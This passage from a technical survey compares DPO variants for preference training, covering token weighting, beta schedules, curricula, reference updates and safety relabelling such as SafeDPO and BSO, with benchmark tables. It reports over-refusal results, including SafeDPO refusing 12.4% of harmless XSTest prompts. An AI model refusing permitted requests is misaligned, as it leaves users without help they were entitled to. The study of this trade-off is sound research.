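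| Weights on rejected tokens | Average, 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.4 |
| Uniform, 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.4 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.9 |

Standard DPO had almost completely failed at this β, so most of the recovery came from the smaller penalty. A uniform weight does more than slow training down. If *R*₍c₎ and *R*₍r₎ (written $R_c$ and $R_r$ below) are the log-probability ratios of the two answers and *u* is the weight on rejected tokens, then

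$$h = \beta\big[u\,(R_c - R_r) + (1-u)\,R_c\big]$$

The first term is the usual DPO gap, and the second rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely. Under standard DPO, both answers can become less likely by the same amount without raising the loss. With *u* below 1, the loss rises when this happens, which probably explains much of the stability.

Choosing the tokens by their gradients added another 2.09 points over uniform weights. More than half of this gain came from HumanEval+, and without that benchmark the average gain was 1.0 point. The HumanEval+ score also varied with the number of data-set directions used. It fell to 63.0, about the same as with uniform weights, with two directions instead of one, but returned to about 75.6 with four or eight. Selecting tokens therefore seems to help, most clearly in code, where a rejected program can share many correct lines with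 the chosen one, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

PORT's weights are all above 1, so its gains could come from larger weights but not from smaller ones. On held-out data, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected answers, while changing ρ had much less effect. Setting ρ to zero at γ = 1.5 would turn PORT into DPO with β multiplied by 1.5, but the published comparison doesn't include that run.

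AttentionPO keeps the total weight fixed, which makes it a better test of credit assignment. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, it scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval (a length-adjusted win rate of 60.8% against 49.0%) but lower on Arena-Hard (52.1% against 54.0%). On a less extensively trained version, it scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval (21.6% against 22.9%) but higher on Arena-Hard (49.7% against 38.5%).

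Token-weighting methods have also done worse when other researchers tested them. In the GAW-PO experiments, AAO averaged 40.52, half a point below DPO, although those researchers kept its thresholds fixed and tested it on maths, code and exam questions instead of chat. TI-DPO, which weights tokens partly by the size of their gradients, also scored slightly below DPO in those experiments. In the AttentionPO experiments, TI-DPO won 9.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons on the less extensively trained Llama, compared with 22.9% for DPO, whose settings came from an earlier search.

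## Changing targets, weights and pair order over a training run

At the start of training, a model's disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong, but it becomes stronger evidence after thousands of pairs. The best target or weight for a pair can therefore change during a run. A schedule can soften the labels by moving the target *p* towards 0.5, or phase in a correction that gives suspect labels a lower *p* or *w*. It can also change β or replace the reference model, both of which alter *h* even if the trained model stays the same.

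A *curriculum* determines which pairs the model trains on at each point in the run, so it is a schedule for the pair weight *w*. If pair *i* has a difficulty $d_i$ between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest), and $c(t)$ is the highest difficulty allowed at step *t*, then

$$w_i(t) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d_i \le c(t)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pair that becomes eligible late in training gets fewer updates, so an experiment that varies the order of pairs can also vary how much weight the hard pairs get.

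### Waiting until the model's evidence means something

At the first step every gap *h* is 0, so the model contradicts no labels. After a few batches the gaps differ from zero, but their signs are hardly better than chance. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and the model's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors. The share of contradicted labels that are really wrong then depends on how often the model ranks two answers correctly:

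| Model's accuracy | Contradicted labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 70% | 37% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |

Reversing every label the model contradicts helps only if the model is more accurate than the labels, which are 80% accurate here. On Anthropic's dialogues without added flips, the best model in the Dr. DPO experiments reached 66% accuracy, although mistakes in the test labels lower that figure. Reversing the labels only on pairs with the most negative gaps is safer, because the model is more likely to be right about those pairs.

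Waiting too long to correct labels causes the opposite problem, because once a model has memorized the wrong labels, its predictions match them. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) measured both effects in ordinary classification. Its method worked best after 15 to 20 passes of training on the noisy labels. Predictions were unstable with a shorter warm-up, and the models began to memorize noise with a longer one. These numbers don't carry over to DPO, which usually runs for only a few passes, so the best time to start correcting may fall within the first pass. PLC-DPO, for example, starts after 7% of training.

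*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the implicit reward gap in two ways. After a warm-up, it mixes another loss into a limited number of pairs to weaken updates that conflict with the preferences the model is learning. It also softly *winsorizes* the highest losses, pulling them towards the rest.

With a strict cap at a loss of 2, a pair with *h* = −3 and a loss of 3.05 would have no gradient. If the excess over the cap counted at a quarter of its value, the pair would keep a gradient weight of 0.24, compared with 0.95 under standard DPO. The smaller weight limits the damage from a wrong label but still lets the model learn slowly from a hard but correct one. Winsorizing needs a warm-up less, because every pair starts with the same loss, 0.69, so there are no extreme values to reduce at first.

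Liu and colleagues trained four base models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set. CompassDPO was consistently more robust than DPO and its main variants, especially when the researchers flipped some labels.

### Iterative data smoothing

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) changes the labels themselves after each pass through the data, to prevent reward models from overfitting after a single pass, as InstructGPT's did.

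They explain the overfitting with an example of three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, the reward model that fits the data best puts C infinitely far above A, and reinforcement learning then favours C. Stopping early prevents this because, after one gradient step from equal rewards, each answer's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference is about 460 for A and at most 1 for C.

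Early stopping also leaves the reward model undertrained on the common comparisons. Iterative data smoothing continues training but updates each target after every pass:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,p_t + \lambda\,\sigma(\Delta r_{t+1})$$

Δ*r* is the reward model's current gap for the pair, and λ sets how fast the target moves towards the prediction. The neural network experiments used λ = 0.7. If the model predicts a probability of 0.6 for a pair with a hard label of 1, the target becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the next prediction is 0.65, the target becomes 0.67. The original label directly contributes 30% of the target after one update, 9% after two and less than 3% after three.

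A simplified version shows why rare comparisons have less influence. Take one pair by itself, whose labels all agree. The gap moves towards the target at speed *s*, which is proportional to the number of comparisons, and the target moves towards the prediction at speed λ:

$$\frac{d\,\Delta r}{dt} = s\,\big(p-\sigma(\Delta r)\big), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \lambda\,\big(\sigma(\Delta r)-p\big)$$

The target therefore falls by λ/*s* for every unit that the gap rises, so *p* = 1 − (λ/*s*)Δ*r*. Both stop when *p* equals σ(Δ*r*):

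| Speed of the gap relative to the target (*s*/λ) | Final target | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 3.36 |

A pair that appears rarely ends up close to a tie, while a common pair keeps a clear preference. The moving target always gives a finite gap, unlike a hard label.

When annotators disagree, though, the method has to stop at the right time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the target and the gap then stop changing only when the target is 0.5 and the gap is zero. If 70% of labels favour A and each label has a target of 0.9 for the response it favours, the average target for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The model's prediction moves towards 0.66, the targets fall towards the prediction, and this repeats until no preference remains. Their guarantee therefore covers only the period after the model has fitted the common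 comparisons and before the targets have moved far.

The researchers tested iterative smoothing on Anthropic's dialogues, which they relabeled using a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. With fixed labels, the reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while with iterative smoothing the test loss kept falling. The researchers also used the reward models to train a small language model with reinforcement learning. With fixed labels, over-optimization began after a few thousand steps, whereas with smoothing the true reward kept rising.

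Part of the steady improvement may come from the training procedure, which restored the best checkpoint so far at the end of each pass because a bad set of updated labels could harm the model. The model that relabelled the data also judged true reward, and the risk of self-confirmation is greater with real annotators. The tests covered only reward models, so they don't show whether the same schedule would help DPO.

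### LSC-DPO and the schedule for β

As *h* grows, standard DPO's gradient weight, 1 − σ(*h*), shrinks. LSC-DPO counters this by changing β after every batch to keep the weight near a chosen level. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, use the rule

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\, \exp\!\big[-\eta\,(\bar h_t - g)\big]$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the average gap in the batch, *g* is the target gap and η controls how strongly β responds. The usual target is 0.4, which corresponds to a gradient weight of 0.40. If the average gap is 0.6 and η is 0.1, β falls by 2%, and so does every gap.

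This method also needs a warm-up. At the start the average gap is near zero, so the rule would raise β by about 4% per step when there is nothing to correct. LSC-DPO therefore applies the rule only after the gradient weight falls to a threshold, typically 0.40 to 0.45. In one run this happened at step 84.

The response must also be weak enough to avoid overshooting the target. Qu and colleagues prove that the control is locally stable if η*g* is below 2, which means η below 5 for a target of 0.4. In their tests, the gradient weight fluctuated widely at η = 5 and didn't settle at the target at η = 8.

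Holding the average gap at 0.4 keeps the model's implied preference at about 60%, the same level as the narrower clamp in *Constitutional AI*. But a label of 0.6 stops the two answers' probabilities from moving further apart, whereas LSC-DPO lowers β so that they can keep separating. If the difference between the log-probability ratios grows from 40 to 100, β falls from 0.01 to 0.004, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The rule uses only the average gap. A batch in which half the pairs have *h* = 4 and the other half have *h* = −3.2 therefore meets the target exactly, even though the model strongly prefers the rejected answer in the second half.

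The researchers trained two models on UltraFeedback and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. They compared LSC-DPO with β-DPO, which sets β from the gaps in each batch, and ε-DPO, which adjusts β by testing small changes to it. For Llama they also tried three preset schedules with the same first and last β as LSC-DPO:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.2% | 17.2% |
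| β-DPO | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| ε-DPO | 19.6% | 19.4% |
| Best preset schedule | 20.3% | – |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7% | 22.1% |

The comparison with preset schedules is fair, and it suggests that responding to the model's progress matters more than simply lowering β. Rho suggests that β-DPO's results are weaker partly because its rule can make β negative. A negative β would train the model towards the rejected answers. LSC-DPO multiplies β by a positive number, so β can't become negative.

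There are still reasons to be cautious about LSC-DPO's 3.5-point gain over DPO. Averages from the Llama runs imply a gradient weight of about 0.42 for LSC-DPO after the control began and 0.39 for DPO, a small difference to explain a gain of that size. DPO's win rate rose from 6.6% with β fixed at 0.8 to 19.2% with β fixed at 0.01, the lowest value tested, so an even smaller β might have closed some of the gap. LSC-DPO was less sensitive to a bad starting value, with a win rate of 15.2% when β started at 0.8, compared with DPO's 6.6%.

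Results also depend on the choice of judge. Qu and colleagues left out Arena-Hard because its original judge is no longer available. When they had GPT-4.1 judge published Llama 3 8B models instead, every preference-trained model scored below its starting model; the DPO model, for example, scored 16.3%, compared with 26.4% for the starting model. Gains on AlpacaEval may therefore be a poor guide to how a newer judge would rate the same answers.

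### Moving the reference model

Because *h* measures change from the reference model, replacing the reference with the current model resets every gap to zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and the difference between a pair's log-probability ratios has reached 30. Then *h* is 3 and the gradient weight is 0.05. Replacing the reference returns the weight to 0.5, and training can add another 30 to the difference. With a fixed reference, that second increase would bring *h* to 6 and the weight down to 0.002. Moving the reference therefore lets the model move further from its starting point, much as a smaller β would.

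It also removes the finite optimum of a soft label if the same pair is reused in later stages. With a target of 0.7, each stage multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 7/3. Relative to the original reference model, the implied preference is 70% after one stage, 84% after two and 93% after three.

Pattnaik and colleagues combined a moving reference with a curriculum in Curri-DPO, a 2024 method for general helpfulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes its three stages. A judge ranks four answers to each prompt. The model trains first on pairs of the best and worst answers, then the best and third-best, then the best and second-best. After each stage, the current model becomes the reference for the next.

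This measure of difficulty works only for comparing pairs from the same prompt. The best and worst answers to one prompt may be closer in quality than the top two answers to another, so an "easy" pair from one prompt can be harder than a "hard" pair from another. Within each stage, Curri-DPO trains on the pairs in random order.

### Staged-Competence

Kumar and colleagues' own method, Staged-Competence, puts all the pairs in the data set on one scale of difficulty. Before preference training, the model writes its own answer to each prompt. A small text-embedding model then measures how similar that answer is to the chosen and rejected ones. If the similarity is 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the pair scores 0.3, and a higher score means an easier pair. Training then works as follows:

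1. Sort the pairs from easiest to hardest and split them into three equal groups.
2. Start with the easiest group, and rank the pairs within it from 0 to 1 by difficulty.
3. At each step, draw a batch from the pairs with a rank no higher than the current threshold, and update the model with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. At the end of the stage, make the current model the new reference and move on to the next group.

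The threshold within a stage of *T* steps is

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

with $c_0$ = 0.01. Half of the group is eligible after a quarter of the stage, and 71% is eligible halfway through. The square root comes from adding new pairs at a rate inversely proportional to the number already in the pool. If *dc*/*dt* = *k*/*c*, then *c*² rises in a straight line, here from $c_0^2$ to 1. The schedule dates from work on machine translation, where it was meant to give the model time to absorb each set of harder examples.

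The schedule also changes how often the model sees each pair. If training draws every batch evenly from the eligible pairs, each of them has a chance proportional to 1/*c*(*t*) of entering a batch. Adding this up from the time the pair becomes eligible gives, relative to the average pair,

$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{d\tau}{\sqrt{\tau}} = 2(1-d)$$

where τ is the fraction of the stage completed and the tiny $c_0$ is set to zero. Over a stage with five passes' worth of steps, the model sees the easiest pair in a group about ten times, a middling pair five times and the hardest almost never. Pairs in the hardest tenth of each group appear 0.5 times on average, so the model skips many of them altogether. Staged-Competence is therefore partly a method for reducing the weight of hard pairs.

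The difficulty score also has weaknesses. It relies on a single sampled answer, and text embeddings capture a passage's topic at least as much as its safety, so an unsafe answer and a refusal that repeats the request can have similar embeddings.

### The safety study

Kumar and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B that lacked built-in safeguards, so any refusals had to come from the new training. Before this training, these versions gave harmful responses to 73–94% of the test prompts. The training data were about 7,400 pairs from a cleaned safety data set, each with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. All methods used the same β and learning rate and, with one small exception, the same number of steps. They ran each method with three random seeds.

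They tested the models on three sets of harmful prompts that differed from the training data. They also tried five automated attacks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. GPT-4o-mini classified the responses. The table averages the results over the three models, and its last column covers the two attacks for which the researchers report all five methods:

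| Method | Order of pairs | Reference model | Harmful response rate | Attack success, two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three groups, random within each | Updated twice | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Staged-Competence | Three groups, growing pool within each | Updated twice | 9.9% | 15.7% |

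Compared with standard DPO, Staged-Competence lowered the harmful response rate by 13.6 percentage points. It also lowered the average attack success rate across all five attacks by 16.5 points, from 37.4% to 20.9%. It had the lowest harmful response rate for every model on every set of prompts. The first version of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) reported somewhat larger reductions of 16% and 20%.

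The reduction in harmful responses looks reliable, but its size varied widely. The harmful response rate fell by 24.8 points for Qwen, but by only 8.2 for Llama and 7.7 for Yi. Qwen was also the least stable under standard DPO, with a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds on one set of prompts. In a separate run on a slightly different split of the data, Staged-Competence had a harmful response rate of 4.0% on Qwen, compared with an average of 13.3% in the main experiment.

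The improvement extended to topics that were rare in training. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. In the more common categories, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. The researchers point out that the fall is larger in the rare categories, although both rates fell by about three quarters.

The judge seems accurate enough for these comparisons. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 mistakes were harmful responses it classified as safe. The true rates of harmful responses are therefore probably a little higher for every method.

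Over-refusal stayed close to zero on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The rate went from 0.1% to 0.3% for Llama and from 1.6% to 1.1% for Yi, and it was zero for Qwen under both methods. Over-refusal was already rare under standard DPO, so the test shows only that the stronger training caused no new problem. MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Llama also lost 3.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while the other two models gained slightly. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests, so they don't show whether the models' written answers became less helpful.

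Two smaller experiments, each with one seed, tested how the benefit depends on model size and the amount of training data. Among Qwen models, the reduction in harmful responses grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. With 75% of the training data, Staged-Competence matched or beat standard DPO trained on all of it. With half the data, it still beat standard DPO on Llama but did worse on Qwen.

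### Order, repetition or a new reference

Comparing the five methods roughly separates the effect of pair order from that of stages and reference updates. Changing from random order to a growing pool reduced harmful responses by 9.6 points with a fixed reference and by 9.1 points with three stages and an updated reference. Adding the stages and reference updates reduced them by 4.5 points with random order and by 4.0 points with the growing pool. The two changes thus had nearly independent effects, and the growing pool's effect was about twice as large.

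Neither order alone nor the reference model alone explains either effect. Sequential training put the pairs in order without reducing the number of hard ones, and it lowered the harmful response rate by only 4.2 points. The growing pool lowered the rate by another 5.4 points, which may be because it repeated easy pairs and skipped hard ones. The researchers could test this by keeping the order random and giving each pair a constant weight of 2(1 − *d*).

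Curri-DPO's 4.5 points are also close to Sequential's 4.2. Its stages run from easy to hard, so order alone might explain its benefit on harmful prompts, and the reference updates might add nothing. The updates look more useful on the two attacks, where adding both them and the stages to the growing pool lowered the success rate by 8.2 points. No method in the comparison updated the reference while training on pairs in fully random order, so the separate effect of the updates remains unknown.

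Any benefit from the updates may come from letting the model move further from its starting point. The log-probability gap between safe and unsafe answers was about 2.5 times as large with Staged-Competence as with standard DPO. Staged-Competence also lowered the probability of unsafe text well beyond the opening words. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as deeper safety training, which would explain why attacks on the start of an answer work less well. Standard DPO with a smaller β might have the same effect, but all the methods used β = 0.1. The effect of order also varies by model. For Qwen, the success rate of one attack was almost the same with Sequential (59.3%) as with random order (60.0%).

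### Hard pairs last, or not at all

Outside safety, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also found that DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2 with pairs in easy-to-hard order than in random order. It treats a pair as harder when the two answers' UltraFeedback ratings are closer. About half the pairs differ by less than 1 point. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B separately on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the pairs with the largest rating differences gave the best results and those with the smallest gave the worst.

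They suggest that DPO handles close pairs badly because it can make both answers less likely, as in Fisch and colleagues' example with two film reviews. Their method, MixDPO, therefore changes the loss as well as the order. It trains on the clear pairs with DPO, then uses ordinary imitation of the chosen answer for the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. In the general loss, close pairs therefore have a DPO weight of zero throughout the run. MixDPO's success is consistent with the claim that DPO is poorly suited to close pairs, and shows that the chosen answers in those pairs can still be useful.

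Other researchers leave out the hardest pairs. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that ambiguous pairs can dominate the gradient when the reference model is a poor match for human preferences. Its method, RAPPO, filters out these pairs. SelectiveDPO (2025) drops pairs with a high DPO loss on a model trained without them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* cites contrary evidence that removing difficult pairs worsened DPO's results on tests of trustworthiness.

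These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "hard" means different things in them. In UltraFeedback, a small rating difference suggests that the two answers are nearly tied or that the label is unreliable. In Kumar and colleagues' data, a hard pair is one where the model's own answer resembles the unsafe response. The right choice may be obvious to a person, and the model may need to learn from that pair. Dropping it would be a mistake, while dropping a near-tie loses little. Both kinds of pair can have a high loss, so a filter like SelectiveDPO's may remove some of each.

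The learning rate complicates any comparison of pair orders. Many DPO runs lower it along a cosine curve, so the average rate in the last third of training is about a tenth of that in the first third. If the hard pairs come last, each has far less influence than an easy pair, even though both are used equally often. A fair test of order would keep the learning rate constant or also run the pairs from hard to easy.

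## Relabelling and weighting pairs by whether an answer is safe

Kumar and colleagues' curriculum used only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, but most public data sets don't guarantee this. An annotator who marks the safer of two answers may be choosing between two harmful ones. If the label records helpfulness, the chosen answer to a dangerous request may be the more harmful one. In both cases, standard DPO can reward a harmful answer. Several methods therefore use separate safety labels for each answer to decide which pairs to reverse, discard or reweight.

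### The PiKacHHU audit

Kumar and colleagues built their data set, PiKacHHU, from 43,452 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. GPT-4o-mini classified every answer as safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. It judged 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. The researchers kept only the 10,931 pairs, out of 92,840, that had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

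In one HH-RLHF pair, the user asks for a US senator's home address. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?", and the rejected answer is a polite refusal. In a PKU-SafeRLHF pair, the user asks how to hide a licence plate to steal petrol. The chosen answer suggests putting the plate in the boot, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help.

The researchers describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as effectively inverted and say that the rejected answer in HH-RLHF is frequently the safer one. Their own counts suggest a different problem. Combining the published percentages with the share of pairs they kept gives all four combinations:

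| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Labels that favour an unsafe answer over a safe one are rare in both data sets. Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contain two harmful answers, and most in HH-RLHF contain two harmless ones. The pairs of harmless answers contain little information about safety, but they still contain information about helpfulness, which the filter discards.

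The judge's errors also affect these figures. Human annotators found that 13 of 100 responses the judge had labelled safe were unsafe, and one of 100 it had labelled unsafe was safe. With the same error rates here, the share of safe rejected answers in HH-RLHF would be about 76% instead of 87%, and the share of unsafe chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF would be about 84%. These corrections are rough because the annotators checked models' responses to harmful prompts.

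### SafeDPO's four cases

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with pairs labelled for helpfulness and also label each answer as safe or unsafe. They want the most helpful model that never gives an unsafe answer, so they set the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity and leave the other rewards unchanged. In the DPO derivation, the best model multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so unsafe answers get zero probability.

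Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's car, and one answer gives clear instructions while the other refuses. The instructions are more helpful in the narrow sense, so they are labelled as the chosen answer. SafeDPO reverses this label. If the other answer also gives instructions, but less clearly, SafeDPO discards the pair because the model should give neither answer any probability. If both answers refuse, one curtly and the other with a suggestion to call the neighbour, SafeDPO keeps the label because both are safe.

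SafeDPO then uses the loss −log σ(*h* − *m*), where the target margin *m* is a fixed number Δ for a safe answer over an unsafe one and zero for two safe answers. With Δ = 10, the value in the main experiments, the gradient weights are:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Treatment | *h* = 0 | *h* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep, with margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
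| Unsafe | Safe | Reverse, with margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard | – | – |

At a gap of 3, a mixed pair has about 21 times the weight of a pair of safe answers, so the margin moves much of the training signal from helpfulness to safety. At β = 0.1, a mixed pair's weight falls to 0.5 only when the difference between the two log-probability ratios reaches 100.

A simpler baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses the helpfulness label if both answers are harmless and the harmlessness label if only one is. It orders those pairs the same way as SafeDPO, but without a margin.

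When both answers are unsafe, *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) keeps the pair and prefers the less helpful answer, because detailed harmful advice is worse than vague harmful advice. Its method, BFPO, uses a squared loss with a finite target for each combination in the table. With the offset set to 0.5, the targets for *h*, in table order, are 0.5, 1, −1 and −0.5, where a negative value favours the less helpful answer. SafeDPO's reason for discarding pairs of unsafe answers applies fully only when both answers already have zero probability. Until then, favouring the vaguer answer may reduce harm, but it can also make that harmful answer more likely.

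### What SafeDPO's proof covers

Kim and colleagues first prove that a large enough finite penalty on unsafe answers gives almost the same best model as a complete ban. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the reference model gives safe answers a total probability of at least δ on every prompt. To keep the total probability of unsafe answers below ε, a sufficient penalty is

$$C = r_{\max} - r_{\min} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

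If rewards span 10 points, β is 0.1, δ is 1% and ε is 0.1%, a penalty of about 11 is enough. They also prove that the loss on the relabelled data equals the DPO loss for the reward with the ban. They show that the margin doesn't change the best model, because the best gap for a mixed pair is already infinite and subtracting a finite number leaves it infinite.

The proof describes the optimum under correct safety labels and data that cover every possible answer. On a finite set of pairs, the loss still allows the model to favour text that appears in no pair, as Fisch and colleagues showed for DPO, and some of that text could be unsafe. Wrong safety labels are also a problem, because the method trains the model to avoid a harmless answer marked as unsafe just as strongly as one that is actually unsafe.

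The margin does matter in practice. Kim and colleagues found that helpfulness got worse at Δ = 50. With a margin that large, mixed pairs keep a weight near 1 however well the model ranks them, which brings back the problem with unweighted DPO.

A model that learns to rank safe answers above unsafe ones may still write unsafe answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, yet its own responses didn't change, even on four prompts from the training data.

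### SafeDPO's results

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. A reward model scored the helpfulness of its answers to the test prompts, on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and DPO with helpfulness labels scores 10. A separate cost model judged whether each answer was harmless:

| Training | Margin | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
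|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0 | 10.0 | 38.6% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10 | 9.2 | 51.6% |
| DPO, pairs with an unsafe chosen answer removed | 0 | 9.0 | 50.5% |
| DPO, pairs with an unsafe chosen answer removed | 10 | 8.8 | 62.1% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0 | 1.0 | 76.8% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 10 | 3.4 | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO | 10 | 4.9 | 97.2% |

Removing the pairs that reward unsafe answers helped much less than SafeDPO, because removal never teaches the model to prefer the safe answer in those pairs. SafeDPO also worked on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, where 95.5–97.9% of answers were harmless. GPT-4 judged all of the main model's answers harmless.

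The researchers conclude that the margin alone gives only modest gains. That is fair for helpfulness labels, but with harmlessness labels the margin cut the share of harmful answers from 23.2% to 6.1% and made the answers more helpful. Harmlessness labels already put the safe answer first in mixed pairs, so SafeDPO has few of them to flip. Its remaining advantage probably comes from discarding pairs in which both answers are unsafe and ranking safe answers by helpfulness.

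The results for helpfulness differ when people rate the answers. Five annotators rated two answers to each of 100 test questions. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 43.0% and 86.8% for the starting model. Safe RLHF, an older method that trains separate reward and cost models and then uses reinforcement learning, scored almost the same as SafeDPO, at 93.2% and 49.7%.

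The reward model had ranked SafeDPO's answers as more helpful than the starting model's, but human annotators found the starting model more helpful. The annotators had instructions to ignore safety when rating helpfulness, so a refusal to explain how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing would count as unhelpful.

The stricter training also increased over-refusal. On XSTest, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 4% for DPO with harmlessness labels and 3.2% for Safe RLHF. On the harmful prompts, 100% of its answers were harmless, compared with 81.5% of DPO's and 84.5% of Safe RLHF's.

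### BSO and the meaning of the margin

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic. SafeDPO's proof shows that the margin doesn't make the optimum worse, but it doesn't explain why the loss should include one or how large it should be. They derive the margin from a finite penalty *C* on unsafe answers.

For example, suppose 70% of people find a harmful answer more helpful than a safe one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the harmful answer's score is 0.85 higher. A penalty of 5 puts the safe answer ahead by 4.15, so it is preferred 98% of the time. Training the model to match this target gives SafeDPO's loss with Δ = *C*, so the margin equals the penalty.

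BSO, short for Bregman Safety Optimization, extends this to a family of losses. Each loss measures the mismatch between two ratios, one from the model and one from the preference data, using a different convex function. In theory all these losses have the same optimum, but they give pairs different gradient weights. The recommended version uses

$$W = \tfrac14\big(R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda}\big), \qquad R = e^{m-h}$$

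where *m* is *C* for a safe answer over an unsafe one and zero otherwise, and λ controls how much influence mixed pairs have. With λ = 0.2, the main setting, the weights are:

| Loss | *h* − *m* = −3 | *h* − *m* = 0 | *h* − *m* = 3 | *h* − *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| BSO | 9.29 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.85 |

SafeDPO's weight can't exceed 1, while BSO gives far more weight to a mixed pair whose gap is still well below the margin. But BSO's weight never falls below about 0.38 and rises again once the gap is large. BSO's loss on a single pair therefore has no lower bound, a weakness it shares with rDPO.

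The published penalty, *C* = 30, makes the weights extreme. At *h* = 0 the formula gives a mixed pair a weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe answers. The training settings cap the total size of each gradient, and this cap must greatly shrink the gradients these weights produce unless the code scales the penalty differently.

BSO's proof also doesn't fully cover the method as used, because its guarantee for a finite penalty applies to the original helpfulness labels. A large penalty makes training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues first reverse some pairs and discard others, choosing the same ones as SafeDPO. Every mixed pair then favours the safe answer, so the best gap for such a pair is infinite again.

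They trained Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and report that BSO improved both helpfulness and harmlessness over SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. DeepSeek-V4, used as a second judge for Llama, also rated BSO best on both. However, BSO worked well only within a narrow range of settings. On Qwen, harmlessness dropped at penalties of 40 or more, and both measures collapsed when λ reached 0.6.

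### Cat-DPO and uneven safety

SafeDPO and BSO use one margin for every kind of harm. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, argue that treating safety as a single number produces a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a few categories. Kumar and colleagues' results for standard DPO, pooled over their three models, have this pattern:

| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful response rate |
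|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
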